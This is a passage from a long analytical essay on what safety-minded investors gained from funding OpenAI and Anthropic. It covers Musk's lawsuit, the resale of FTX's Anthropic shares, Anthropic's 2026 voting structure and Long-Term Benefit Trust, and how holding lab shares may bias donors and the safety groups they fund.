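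A safety-minded investor would try to get something like a release veto by contract, but rarely could. At OpenAI, two state officials secured one under pressure from outside campaigners, after every director with a link to Open Philanthropy had left. The officials had legal power over OpenAI that no donor or shareholder had, because OpenAI's assets belonged to a charity and the law does not let a charity simply hand its assets to investors. In this respect, founding OpenAI as a nonprofit did more for its later governance than the board seat did. Karnofsky may have helped preserve the nonprofit structure in 2019, but he did not create it.

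### Musk's donations and lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, more than Open Philanthropy did, and wanted much more in return. In 2017 the founders discussed giving him a majority of a new for-profit company and the right to appoint four of its 12 directors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He told a jury in 2026 that his majority was supposed to shrink quickly. Brockman and Sutskever had feared it would not, and had written to him that the structure could let him become a dictator over the most powerful AI. The talks collapsed, and he left a few months later. In 2023 he started a competitor, xAI.

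His money gave him a great deal of influence while OpenAI depended on it. When he threatened to withdraw it, the founders looked for other funders, and the lab became more commercial than it had been with him.

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he paid for into a business. He asked for damages, Altman's removal and an end to the for-profit structure. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come without conditions. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a jury found that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

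The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken faith with its donors, so the case doesn't settle what a donor in Musk's position could enforce by suing in time. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge had suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the date when Musk's time to sue ran out was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. There was no public sign of a ruling on the appeal by early December 2026.

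## What did safety-minded investors gain at Anthropic?

Anthropic gave safety-minded investors a better chance to keep a lab careful than DeepMind or OpenAI had. Its founders already believed AI was dangerous, and had left OpenAI partly because they thought it gave too little attention to safety. Tallinn, Moskovitz and the other first-round investors only had to help them stay careful once the company had customers, rivals and very large expenses.

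### The first investors

It is unclear who made the first contact. Forbes.kz reports that Amodei approached Tallinn in early 2021, while Semafor reports that Tallinn heard during the pandemic that Amodei was leaving OpenAI and contacted him immediately. The accounts can both be true if they talked first and Amodei asked for money later. But if Tallinn sought out Amodei before Anthropic began raising money, it isn't obvious that he took a place another investor was about to fill.

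Tallinn led the round despite his doubts. He worried that one more lab meant "proliferation" and that investing might signal approval. Before investing, he discussed the second concern with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who worked together at Yudkowsky's institute.

His fellow investors were a mixed group. The Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Polaris Ventures, according to the EA Forum) and James McClave invested in both of the first two rounds. Semafor's *AI industry's tight-knit leadership class reinforced* reports that Demis Hassabis was also an early investor. If so, the head of Google DeepMind owned part of a competitor. Hassabis has worried about AI for as long as almost anyone in the industry, but he also had his own lab to run, and it is hard to guess what he would have wanted Anthropic to do when those worries conflicted with his lab's interests.

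Anthropic did not publish a valuation when it announced either round, so the figures in circulation either come from memory, like Wei Dai's $1 billion for the Series A, or are estimated from the size of someone's stake.

### Tallinn's choice of director

Tallinn turned down a board seat but wanted someone he trusted to have one. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher at Open Philanthropy who had previously run Yudkowsky's institute. "I was looking for someone I felt was a good representative" of his worries, he told Semafor.

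Muehlhauser did join the board, which makes this the clearest example of a safety-minded investor getting something specific from Anthropic, but Tallinn may not deserve all the credit. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was married to Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz, another investor in the round, funded most of Open Philanthropy's work. The founders could easily have thought of Muehlhauser, or someone very like him, without Tallinn's help.

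Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in 2024. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* announced that he was leaving to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy and that Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, was joining. Muehlhauser explained that the board seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy. One critic questioned why it should, arguing that something may be wrong at Anthropic if one of its directors cannot comfortably work for an organisation that wants strong regulation.

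Others with similar concerns, including Tallinn and Karnofsky, have run into the same difficulty. Two of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's original five trustees had also left by April 2024. Jason Matheny left to avoid conflicts with the policy work of the RAND Corporation, the research institute he headed, and Paul Christiano left to head AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. People who know a lot about AI risk and care about it usually have other jobs in the same small field, and those jobs conflict with governing a lab. Venture capitalists don't have this problem, because sitting on company boards is a normal part of their work.

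In 2023, Anthropic announced that Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital who specialises in software companies, was joining its board in connection with its Series C. After Muehlhauser left, she was the only director who had come to the board through an investment.

| Director | Background | On the board | How they got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive | From the early years | Founder |
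| Daniela Amodei | Co-founder and president | From the early years | Founder |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Open Philanthropy | Until 2024 | Tallinn argued for him |
| Yasmin Razavi | Spark Capital | Since 2023 | Series C |
| Jay Kreps | Confluent | Since 2024 | The trust |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Since 2025 | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft, former White House official | Since 2026 | Apparently the trust |
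| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Since April 2026 | The trust |

Nobody who joined after Muehlhauser had made a career of studying AI risk, though that doesn't mean they ignore it. Anthropic said it appointed Hastings partly for his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Narasimhan has spent years getting medicines approved by regulators, which may be decent preparation for deciding whether a model is safe to release. But Tallinn would not have named them to represent his worries, and he had no formal say in choosing them.

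### What happened to FTX's shares

SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) dates Anthropic's Series B announcement to 29 April 2022. The company then had about 40 employees. FTX and its sister company Alameda Research supplied about $500 million, or 86% of the money. Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues who later pleaded guilty to fraud, were also named as investors.

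All three would have looked like careful investors in early 2022. Their non-voting shares protected the company better than anyone's judgement of their character did.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, seven months after the Series B. Its shares in Anthropic became part of the bankruptcy estate, whose managers had to raise as much money as possible for FTX's creditors. Their job did not include finding a buyer who cared about AI safety, and creditors would have had good reason to object if the managers had accepted less money from one.

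They sold the shares in two batches in 2024. The largest buyer in the first was ATIC Third International Investment, a company aligned with Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of the United Arab Emirates. It bought close to $500 million worth, according to Unchained. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried and Ellison had once worked, bought nearly $100 million worth, and its head of quantitative research, Craig Falls, personally bought another $20 million worth. Funds managed by Fidelity paid $44 million. The venture firm HOF Capital and the Ford Foundation also bought shares.

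The estate sold its last 15 million shares a little over two months later. Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale* reports that the venture fund G Squared bought about 4.5 million of them for $135 million, and that hedge funds and investment companies bought most of the rest. Both sales were at $30 a share and together raised about $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid. BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* gives a lower total, which can't be right, since the first sale alone raised about $900 million. It also reports that creditors argued over the proceeds, with some insisting that the shares should benefit FTX's customers.

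Anthropic's 2022 valuation was probably lower than the roughly $6.3 billion implied by press reports that FTX paid $500 million for 8% of the company. FTX's shares sold for $1.3 billion in 2024. If they were 8% of Anthropic, the company was then worth about $16 billion, which is plausible for that year. So 8% was probably what remained of FTX's stake after two years of dilution, and its original stake was larger.

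The resale undid any displacement of other investors that the Series B had achieved. Even if Bankman-Fried had sincerely wanted to keep an indifferent investor out, and had succeeded, two years later a Gulf state's investment company owned more than a third of the shares he had bought. This was in 2024, the year Anthropic was turning down Saudi money on national security grounds. The Ford Foundation also bought some of the shares, but charitable foundations invest their endowments to pay for their grants, so its purchase is not evidence that it had any view on AI.

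FTX is an extreme case, but shares also change hands for ordinary reasons. Investors die, divorce or need cash, and most venture funds have to return money to their own backers after about ten years. If a safety-minded investor wants a stake to serve the same purpose for decades, then before anything goes wrong they have to transfer it to an entity that will bind later holders, such as a foundation with a written purpose.

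FTX's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, so their change of owner in the bankruptcy made very little difference to how the company was run. For the same reason, it would have made little difference if Bankman-Fried had been honest and kept the shares. If they had carried votes, the bankruptcy would have given about 3% of the vote to ATIC, an investor the founders had not chosen.

### The 2026 share structure

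Anthropic applied the same principle to nearly all its shareholders when it prepared to go public. The founders' Class F share has 50.1% of the general vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. Anthropic called this a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" in the filing.

The board has seven directors. Zinner explains that the general vote elects three of them, so the founders can fill those seats alone, and the trust elects the other four. The founders would keep their majority in the general vote even if they gave away nearly all their other shares, because Class F would still carry 50.1% of it.

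Two provisions give ordinary shareholders a little influence. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to cast the Class F vote, it follows the split among the public's Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg. The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, which would require five founders to leave. Class A holders could then elect three directors, but the trust would still elect four because its share does not expire.

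Until then, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to the filing. Business partners have even less say. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all in Class N shares, which carry no general vote. Class N shares turn into Class A when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake this way, the buyers would get votes that Amazon never had, but Class A would still have 49.9% of the vote, split among more holders.

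Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, presents the structure as a trade-off. It may protect long-term research from shareholders who want faster returns, but it also lets a small group of people decide how safe is safe enough. The trade-off is rather starker for investors, because the rules treat shareholders who want more safety tests the same as those who want fewer. If Tallinn wanted Anthropic to double its safety research, he would lose the vote, just as a pension fund would if it wanted to cut that research.

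The better this structure works, the weaker the case for buying shares to keep out someone worse, because replacing a careless shareholder prevents no damage if that shareholder could do none. In late 2026 somebody could still buy Anthropic shares to make money for good causes, or because they thought the founders deserved support, but not to protect the company from a less scrupulous buyer.

Careless shareholders still have some influence because they can sell. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors could value the shares less because Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, has a duty to balance profit against its mission. A lower price would matter to a company that pays employees partly in shares and may need to sell more. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure,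 with $70.7 billion of that due within a year of September 2026. The company estimated that it would keep about $117 billion from the November sale, which is enough to pay the first year's bills without going back to investors, but not all of the commitments. Unless revenue covers the rest, the founders will have to consider what future buyers of its shares and bonds want, even though those buyers cannot outvote them.

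A careful investor could also sell, but would have almost no effect on the price. Thousands of shareholders will sell if Anthropic delays a profitable model, while probably few would sell because it released one too early.

Early investors may deserve some credit for the structure itself if their patience gave the founders time to design it. But Amazon and dozens of investment funds bought in after Anthropic had announced the trust and its right to choose a majority of the board, and Google, which already owned shares, went on to invest far more. Evidently a lab as attractive as Anthropic could get commercial investors to accept unusual governance, so the structure depended more on the founders wanting it and being in demand than on having shareholders who shared their worries.

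### How much power does the trust have?

If shareholders can't restrain the founders, the trust is the only body inside Anthropic that might. People who follow the company closely disagree about whether it could.

An Anthropic employee defended the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust on LessWrong in 2025. He argued that the trust's right to appoint most of the board was real, and that the company could not remove that right without the trustees' consent or some extremely difficult amendments. Anthropic also consulted the trustees about changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company thinks it needs as its models become more capable, and sent them reports on a new model's abilities and safeguards before releasing it. In his view, the trust was a backstop meant to keep the company to its mission over many years as the money grew and new people took over, and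 it did not need to manage daily operations.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the best-known case against the trust, raised the possibility that anyone who read the trust's governing documents, which were not then public, would see at once that it had no real power. Discussion of the post raised the broader worry that rules giving such a body real power are hard to write, and that people can fail without intending sabotage. Even good rules might not help, since OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out.

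Another critic, replying to the employee, accepted that the trust had strong legal powers but doubted that it used them. The critic said the trustees had made their appointments late, left places on the trust empty, and chosen directors with other jobs and little expertise in AI safety. As far as an outsider could tell, Anthropic's executives had about as much influence over the choice of directors as the trustees did. The critic also cited a *Time* article that paraphrased Anthropic's top lawyer as assuring investors that what happened at OpenAI could not happen there. The critic argued that this assurance leads people to expect the trust not to do anything drastic, which makes it harder for the trust to act. The employee replied that the article was wrong on several points.

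This critic still thought Anthropic was the best governed of the companies trying to build human-level AI, though he said that was not a very high bar. He credited Amodei and the other executives, not the trust.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment had given directors chosen by the trust a majority on the board. Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the trust's record as the share sale approached, asked whether it really elected most of the board and answered "Kinda." There is some reason to hesitate, because a majority of seven is four, and the trust reaches it only if Liddell counts as its appointee along with Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. Zinner also says that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If the approver can refuse, the trust is certain of choosing only three directors, the same number as the founders.

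The filing also led Mowshowitz to conclude that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The employees' say presumably comes from Class E shares, which go to employees other than the founders, have no financial value and carry votes only on certain limited matters. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, his staff had no legal standing and got him back by threatening to leave. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, his co-founders and staff might be able to reverse the decision without anyone having to resign.

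This arrangement may be reasonable. A lab's employees may notice that something is going wrong sooner than a retired central banker would, and requiring both groups to agree is safer than letting the founders alone overrule the trust. But Anthropic's employees own many shares, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and they would be voting on whether to keep the people who had made those shares valuable. The trust will probably be weakest when a cautious decision would cost employees a lot of money.

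It matters, too, who the trustees are. They choose their own successors, in consultation with the company, and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. In October 2026 there were four of them:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a think tank on national security;
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
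- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security.

The fifth seat was vacant, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background in law and international affairs Anthropic had praised when he joined, was no longer a trustee. Anthropic describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, among other subjects, but none of the four trustees became known for work in that field. The two original trustees who came closest, Christiano and Matheny, had left more than two years earlier. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and expects it to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left.

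On this evidence, the trust has formal power, which critics feared it lacked, but they may well be right that it has little power in practice. It appears able to protect the board from a takeover by outside shareholders. It is much less likely to stop the founders from doing something they and their employees want. No public dispute has yet tested the trust's power.

Safety-minded investors have no special access to Anthropic's trustees, who the company says advise its leaders on critical decisions, particularly about the risks of AI. Tallinn could write to a trustee such as Bernanke with his concerns, but so could any well-known safety researcher who had never owned a share.

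### "Plan A failed"

In April 2023, less than two years after leading Anthropic's Series A, Tallinn complained to Semafor about people who worried about AI in private but avoided doing anything about it in public. The founders were as worried as he had thought, but their worry wasn't doing enough to change what they did in public.

The pause letter of March 2023 is a useful test of Tallinn's influence because he clearly wanted the labs to sign it and it would not have legally bound them. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company had a policy of not signing petitions, and the company added that it was helpful for people to debate approaches to safety. We don't know how hard Tallinn had pressed Anthropic beforehand. But if he couldn't get Anthropic to sign a letter after leading its first funding round, he would presumably have even less success getting it to stop training a model.

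However, Tallinn and his fellow investors may have done some good merely by not objecting when Anthropic delayed the release of Claude, its chatbot. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released Claude much earlier but had waited in order to deal with safety concerns. A commercial shareholder might have opposed that decision, which Anthropic made before a venture capitalist joined its board. Tallinn also praised the company's research on "Constitutional AI", a method of training a model to follow a written set of principles, and still rated Anthropic far above other labs for safety.

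The founders' decision to wait is about the best case for the modest form of influence, in which careful investors leave well-meaning founders alone, but it is not a very strong one. Nobody has suggested that an investor asked them to wait, and they had picked patient shareholders because they already expected to make choices like this. A venture firm on the board might have argued against waiting, but the Pentagon dispute three years later suggests that Amodei does not mind arguing with his investors.

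Axios still described that dispute as unresolved in June 2026. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation. Anthropic won that ruling without the compromise that many of its shareholders had wanted.

Anthropic also revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. Shareholders have no formal role in such changes, which go to the board after the company consults the trustees. No investor is publicly known to have asked for the revision or tried to prevent it, though someone may have done so privately. But when commercial investors were unhappy about the Pentagon, reporters heard within days, and there has been no similar report of a safety-minded shareholder objecting to the policy.

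Anthropic's founders would probably have done most of what the company has done for safety even with different shareholders. They held back Claude, set up the trust and refused the Pentagon because they believed in these things. Having Tallinn and Moskovitz as early backers did not stop them from refusing to sign the letter, taking Gulf money or building ever more capable models. The early investors can reasonably be credited only with some help with recruiting, Muehlhauser's time on the board, and a couple of years in which no director represented a venture firm, all of which the founders also wanted.

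Anthropic's plans changed greatly between its Series A in 2021 and its stock market filing in 2026. In the Series A announcement, it quoted Amodei as expecting "to concentrate on research in the immediate term", with the aim of making AI systems more reliable and easier to understand. By October 2026, on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the core of the business plan was to have AI improve AI, and the company believed it would lose to its rivals otherwise. It was willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it would not slow down its research unless the rest of the industry did too. Mowshowitz also thought the filing understated both the danger and how much Anthropic was willing to give up for safety, since a company selling shares wants to look like a normal one.

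Investors who backed Anthropic in 2021 to avoid a race did not get what they wanted. Those who expected a race anyway, and wanted at least one of the leading labs to have founders who took the danger seriously, did rather better. But this second group was relying on the founders' argument that it is good for a careful lab to be among the leaders, which could have been true regardless of who else was waiting to invest.

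By 2023, Tallinn himself favored a different approach. He told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI and the other big labs were advancing so fast that even conscientious companies could no longer keep AI under control. He now thought the best thing governments could do was limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a new model. He would not need a stake in any lab to argue for that limit, and it would also apply to labs he had never invested in.

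## What does owning the stake do to the investor's giving and judgement?

Tallinn kept his Anthropic shares after concluding that careful companies could no longer keep AI under control. His case for investing in AI rests as much on money as on influence. In the 2025 LessWrong exchange about his investments, he described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and said that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute follow similar policies. He was open to improving it, but asked that any improvement take into account that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, that the amount he gives away tracks his wealth, and that his giving matters more if AI progresses faster.

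The point about founders repeats the displacement premise. The points about his wealth and the speed of AI are a separate argument for investing.

### Shares that pay when the danger is greatest

A hedge is an investment that pays out when its owner most needs the money, as fire insurance does. If AI improves quickly, shares in AI companies become very valuable just when people worried about AI have the most work to fund. If it improves slowly, the shares do badly, but the work is less urgent.

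Suppose a donor has $10 million to invest now and give away in five years. Fast and slow progress are equally likely. A stake in an AI lab will be worth $40 million if progress is fast and nothing if it is slow, while an ordinary index fund will be worth $20 million either way, so the two have the same average return. Suppose also that each million dollars of grants does three units of good if progress is fast and one if it is slow. The expected good is then:

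- AI stake: ½ × 40 × 3 + ½ × 0 × 1 = 60
- Index fund: ½ × 20 × 3 + ½ × 20 × 1 = 40

The stake does 50% more good, although it is no better as an investment. Anthropic's early shares were also a far better investment than this stake. If Wei Dai is right that the Series A valued the company at $1 billion, its value had risen about 1,500-fold by the listing in November 2026. Even if dilution had cut an early investor's percentage by two thirds, they would still have had about $500 for every dollar they put in.

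But a donor can't pay researchers with shares that can't be sold. When a commenter asked Tallinn whether he had taken any profits out of Anthropic, he answered that illiquidity was a big constraint on his philanthropy, and that if very little time remains, his policy "does not work too well". Suppose that in half of the example's fast futures, the crisis comes before the donor can sell. The stake's score then falls from 60 to 30, well below the index fund's. The stake beats the fund only if the donor can sell in time in more than two thirds of the fast futures.

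Anthropic took five and a half years to get from its Series A to a stock exchange. Companies usually make early holders wait some months after a listing before they sell, so much of this money was probably still tied up in December 2026. The hedge therefore works best if AI advances quickly but still leaves investors time to sell their shares and use the money.

### How much money there is

Tallinn makes many of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A critic put the fund's grants at $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024. Tallinn added that about half of his philanthropy does not appear on the fund's list, so his total for 2024 may have been around $80 million.

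The critic also asked why the fund's evaluators could not make some grants they wanted to, when Tallinn's wealth could apparently have covered them. Tallinn blamed illiquidity and cryptocurrency prices, among other things. He also pointed out that the fund combines its evaluators' estimates of how useful each additional dollar would be, with no sharp cutoff, so some worthwhile grants will always go unfunded.

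The listing should loosen this constraint. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (2026) that it created enormous fortunes for Anthropic's co-founders, early employees and investors. Forbes.kz credits the company with making Tallinn a billionaire. Giving away $1 billion evenly over ten years would mean $100 million a year, somewhat more than he seems to have given in 2024.

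Moskovitz and Tuna, by contrast, moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it, according to the New York Times article that Jacobine reproduces. The stake would have been worth billions of dollars by the time of the listing. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't easily track the money.

The founders' promises are much larger and less binding. The seven founders held about $99 billion in stock at the last private price and have pledged to give away 80%, or about $79 billion. But Anthropic describes the pledge in its filing as voluntary and revocable (Sataua 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). According to Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, the figures Anthropic gave prospective investors offered a glimpse of how much money nonprofits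 would soon receive and what this would cost shareholders.

Not all of this will go to AI safety, because donors connected with Anthropic also care about global health and animal welfare. But if a tenth of the founders' pledge went to safety, it would be nearly $8 billion, about a hundred times Tallinn's estimated giving in 2024.

### Too much of one company's stock

The hedge works less well when many philanthropists have stakes in Anthropic. A 2026 LessWrong post argued that philanthropists concerned with the long-term future hold far too much of their wealth in the company. If Anthropic does well, they all become rich together, and each extra dollar does less good because others have already paid for the best projects. An extra dollar would do a lot of good if Anthropic did badly, because money would then be short everywhere.

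In the earlier example, a million dollars did three units of good if progress was fast. Suppose that billions of dollars in donations from other Anthropic shareholders reduce this to 0.8. The stake's score is now ½ × 40 × 0.8 = 16, and the index fund's is 8 + 10 = 18. With these returns, the stake beats the fund only if a dollar still does more good in the fast future than in the slow one after others have given. Tallinn could reasonably assume this in 2021, when few donors cared about AI safety and hardly any of them owned shares in a frontier lab, but he can be much less sure of it now.

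The post put more weight on the simpler argument that other investments offer better returns for the risk, mostly through leverage (investing borrowed money). Some of the author's collaborators disputed this. One commenter guessed that Anthropic's stock was three to five times as risky as a broad market fund, but admitted that there was little to compare it with because no company had ever grown so large so quickly. Others worried that large leveraged bets on AI suppliers might speed up chip development, whereas keeping shares in Anthropic changes very little.

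The author also considered whether donations would do more or less good if Anthropic led the industry. Outside researchers might get better access to its models, which would make grants more useful. But Anthropic would probably have done some of the easiest safety work itself, leaving less for donors to fund. The author thought the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Keeping control of the company might have been a reason not to sell. The author hoped the founders would get shares with extra votes, so that everyone could sell without giving up control. The founders' Class F share now makes that possible, so a safety-minded holder who follows the proceeds policy has little reason left to keep the whole stake instead of moving at least part of it into other investments.

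### Can the grants make up for the harm?

The proceeds policy can be added to the formula for whether to invest:

net benefit = *q*·*d* − *s*·*a* − *e* + *g*

Here *g* is the good that the grants do beyond what the investor could have funded by putting the same money into something harmless. In the last worked example, an investor who was 95% sure the lab would get its money anyway was exactly indifferent, so any positive *g* would tip that investor towards buying.

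In 2021, *g* was potentially very large, because no listed stock was going to return $500 for every dollar invested. It is much smaller for someone who buys Anthropic shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation, and if the LessWrong post is right, it may be negative. So *g*, like influence, was greatest when the displacement premise was most doubtful.

A large *g* also depends on the grants doing good. The critic asked Tallinn whether the safety work he had funded at and around AI companies made up for the development and extra competition it had encouraged. Tallinn agreed that this was a real question and wrote that "sign uncertainty sucks", referring to the difficulty of knowing whether a grant helps or hurts. He said it comes up regularly when his fund decides on grants. Open Philanthropy's disputed grant to OpenAI is a good example of this uncertainty.

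Timing makes the problem worse, because any speed-up a lab gets from an early investment comes years before the profits. If the investment did bring dangerous AI closer, the researchers whom the profits pay for will have less time to do their work. An investor who expects that others would have supplied all the money anyway can ignore this, but then the defence depends mostly on the displacement premise, from which it was supposed to be separate.

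### Why Wei Dai turned the shares down

Wei Dai worried that joining Anthropic's first funding round would give him a conflict of interest, which he described as becoming biased in favour of Anthropic in his thoughts and speech. He also worried about adding to the danger and seeming to approve of the company. He doubted that its leaders would be careful enough, based on what he had gathered of Amodei's views on safety from a private document called "The Big Blob of Compute".

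He had considered whether Anthropic was inviting people like him to invest because it wanted them to hold it to account. But as he remembers it, they would have invested through an SPV with no votes of their own, and the manager who would have voted for them was not known for worrying much about AI safety. Anthropic explained that this arrangement is common among startups, which he accepted as true, but he concluded that the company apparently wanted their implicit endorsement.

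If his memory is right, the displacement argument would have applied in reverse in his case, because a worried investor would have supplied the money while someone less worried cast the votes. He could have done good with the shares only by giving away the profits.

A $50,000 investment at a $1 billion valuation, diluted by two thirds, would have been worth about $25 million at the listing, which could have done a lot of good. Wei Dai connected his dilemma to a debate about "strategy stealing", the idea that well-meaning agents can keep up with ruthless ones by copying how they get rich. He asked how he was supposed to copy a strategy that he thought was wrong. People with his scruples end up with a smaller share of the world's money, and his refusal to invest doesn't solve that problem.

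One reader asked whether he could prove that he had refused because of the danger, and not because he expected a poor return. He first mentioned it publicly in 2023. He said he had kept quiet until then because it seemed bad manners to discuss views from a private document. That was two years too late to count as proof, but well before anyone had made a fortune from the shares.

### Four objections to investing and speaking out

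One critic told Wei Dai that he could have invested and stated his disagreements publicly, and warned against a "purity spiral", in which people compete to avoid moral compromise. Another commenter gave four reasons why investing and speaking out would not have worked, including that early investors are hard to replace. That is probably less true of a single small investor like Wei Dai than of a whole group.

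Endorsement is a more serious matter. In the commenter's view, most of Anthropic's early talent came because people in AI safety seemed to approve of the company. He or she concluded that this approval accounts for a very large part of Anthropic's value, and that more investment from them would have attracted still more talent. Tallinn was less sure how much the endorsement had helped. The Anthropic employee who defended the Long-Term Benefit Trust wrote that he joined in 2021 because it seemed an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well. He might have thought so without considering who the investors were, since the founders had reputations of their own. But the investors and founders belonged to the same small community, so the investors' approval probably had some effect.

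A disclaimer could reduce this harm if it came early enough. Tallinn's critic suggested that he publish his concerns about a company before investing in it, so that engineers considering a job there would know what to watch for. Tallinn said he could not remember worrying that a startup outside AI might do more harm than good, so most investors would have had no practice writing such disclaimers.

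The commenter's next objection was that an investor who criticizes a company will lose access to its later funding rounds, and that the company usually asks for silence implicitly. Exclusion would have been a real loss to Wei Dai in 2021. It is a smaller one now that Anthropic is listed, because the company can't stop its critics from buying shares on an exchange.

The last objection is the most important for the proceeds policy. Investors who own part of a leading lab stand to lose a great deal of money by criticising it or lobbying for regulation that would lower its value. For example, an investor with a $1 billion stake in Anthropic would lose $100 million by helping to pass a law that cut the company's value by a tenth. Investors also spend time with people who have strong reasons to win them over to the lab's side.

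This matters even to a holder who plans to give everything away. That holder would lose $100 million of grants, more than Tallinn seems to have given in all of 2024, and could sincerely wonder whether the law would do more good than the grants. Most people find it much harder to distrust their wish for more money for a good cause than to distrust their own greed, and someone with that wish can talk themselves out of supporting one law after another.

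Tallinn himself believes that investing affects what people think. He suspects that venture capitalists tend to deny the dangers of AI because they almost never meet a startup that does more harm than good, and because admitting doubts makes it harder to raise money. He recalled an event in San Francisco where top technology executives said they wanted to create "lots of externalities", as if side effects on other people could only be good. Tallinn has no outside backers to please, but he owns the same kind of asset.

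Anthropic is also worried about this. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous workplace site that they had honestly said they would not be happy. The question can identify people who admit to the problem, but later candidates also learn from it what to say.

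The Anthropic employee took a better precaution by writing down the events that would make him resign, some before he joined and others as new topics arose. He also committed not to count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. An investor could do the same before buying, while the shares are still worth little. The commenter who raised the four objections did not think they were impossible to overcome, and knew of at least one Anthropic investor who had plausibly been right to invest. But the commenter thought the vast majority had done nothing to counteract the problems and had simply caused harm.

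### Safety groups that depend on the same shares

The bias may spread from shareholders to the organisations they fund. A 2026 essay on the EA Forum argued that if Anthropic's shareholders fund most of the groups that evaluate and criticise the company, those groups will become less able to say that it should be stopped. Nobody has to order this, because donors who work at Anthropic, or know people who do, will naturally think well of research that fits the company's plans, and groups that want to shut the labs down will receive less money. The essay compared this to drug companies paying for doctors' training, which favours their products even if nobody lies.

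Such claims are hard to test, but the essay made predictions for the next five years. If it is right, money from Anthropic shares should come to provide more than about 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI should grow more slowly than the others. The essay is wrong if most of the money comes from outside the industry and the groups' findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic.

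The essay gave several counterarguments. A community may simply be funding what it believes in. Anthropic employs thousands of people who disagree with each other, and some may donate to groups that want a pause. Governments and older foundations have also begun to fund the field. A commenter replied that Anthropic had hired believers to begin with, so its staff might agree with each other more than its size suggests.

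Bass (2026), a hostile critic, made the accusation far more aggressively on X in September 2026, calling for a Congressional investigation. He claimed that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, depends on more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock held by the foundation Good Ventures, which received it from Moskovitz. Moskovitz's spokesman would not say where the shares went, so this is unconfirmed. Bass also argued that the same money pays for alarming journalism about AI, which he considers advertising for Anthropic's models. If so, both praise for Anthropic and warnings about its technology would show that a funded group serves Anthropic's interests, and nothing the group published could count in its favour. An evaluation that METR softened or delayed because of its funders would be better evidence.

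Some evidence counts against the cruder forms of the charge. Tallinn co-founded the institute that organised the pause letter, which Anthropic would not sign. His published grant priorities have included legal liability for AI companies, speed limits on AI development and a global off-switch, all of which could cost Anthropic money. His LessWrong critic still found them too soft, because he thought companies would find loopholes in such complicated schemes, and suggested funding local campaigns against new data centres. Tallinn thanked the critic, said the list badly needed an update, and passed the comments on to the people drafting it. A donor might have chosen those priorities because of his shares, or just because he prefers laws to protests.

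### Tallinn asks for a halt

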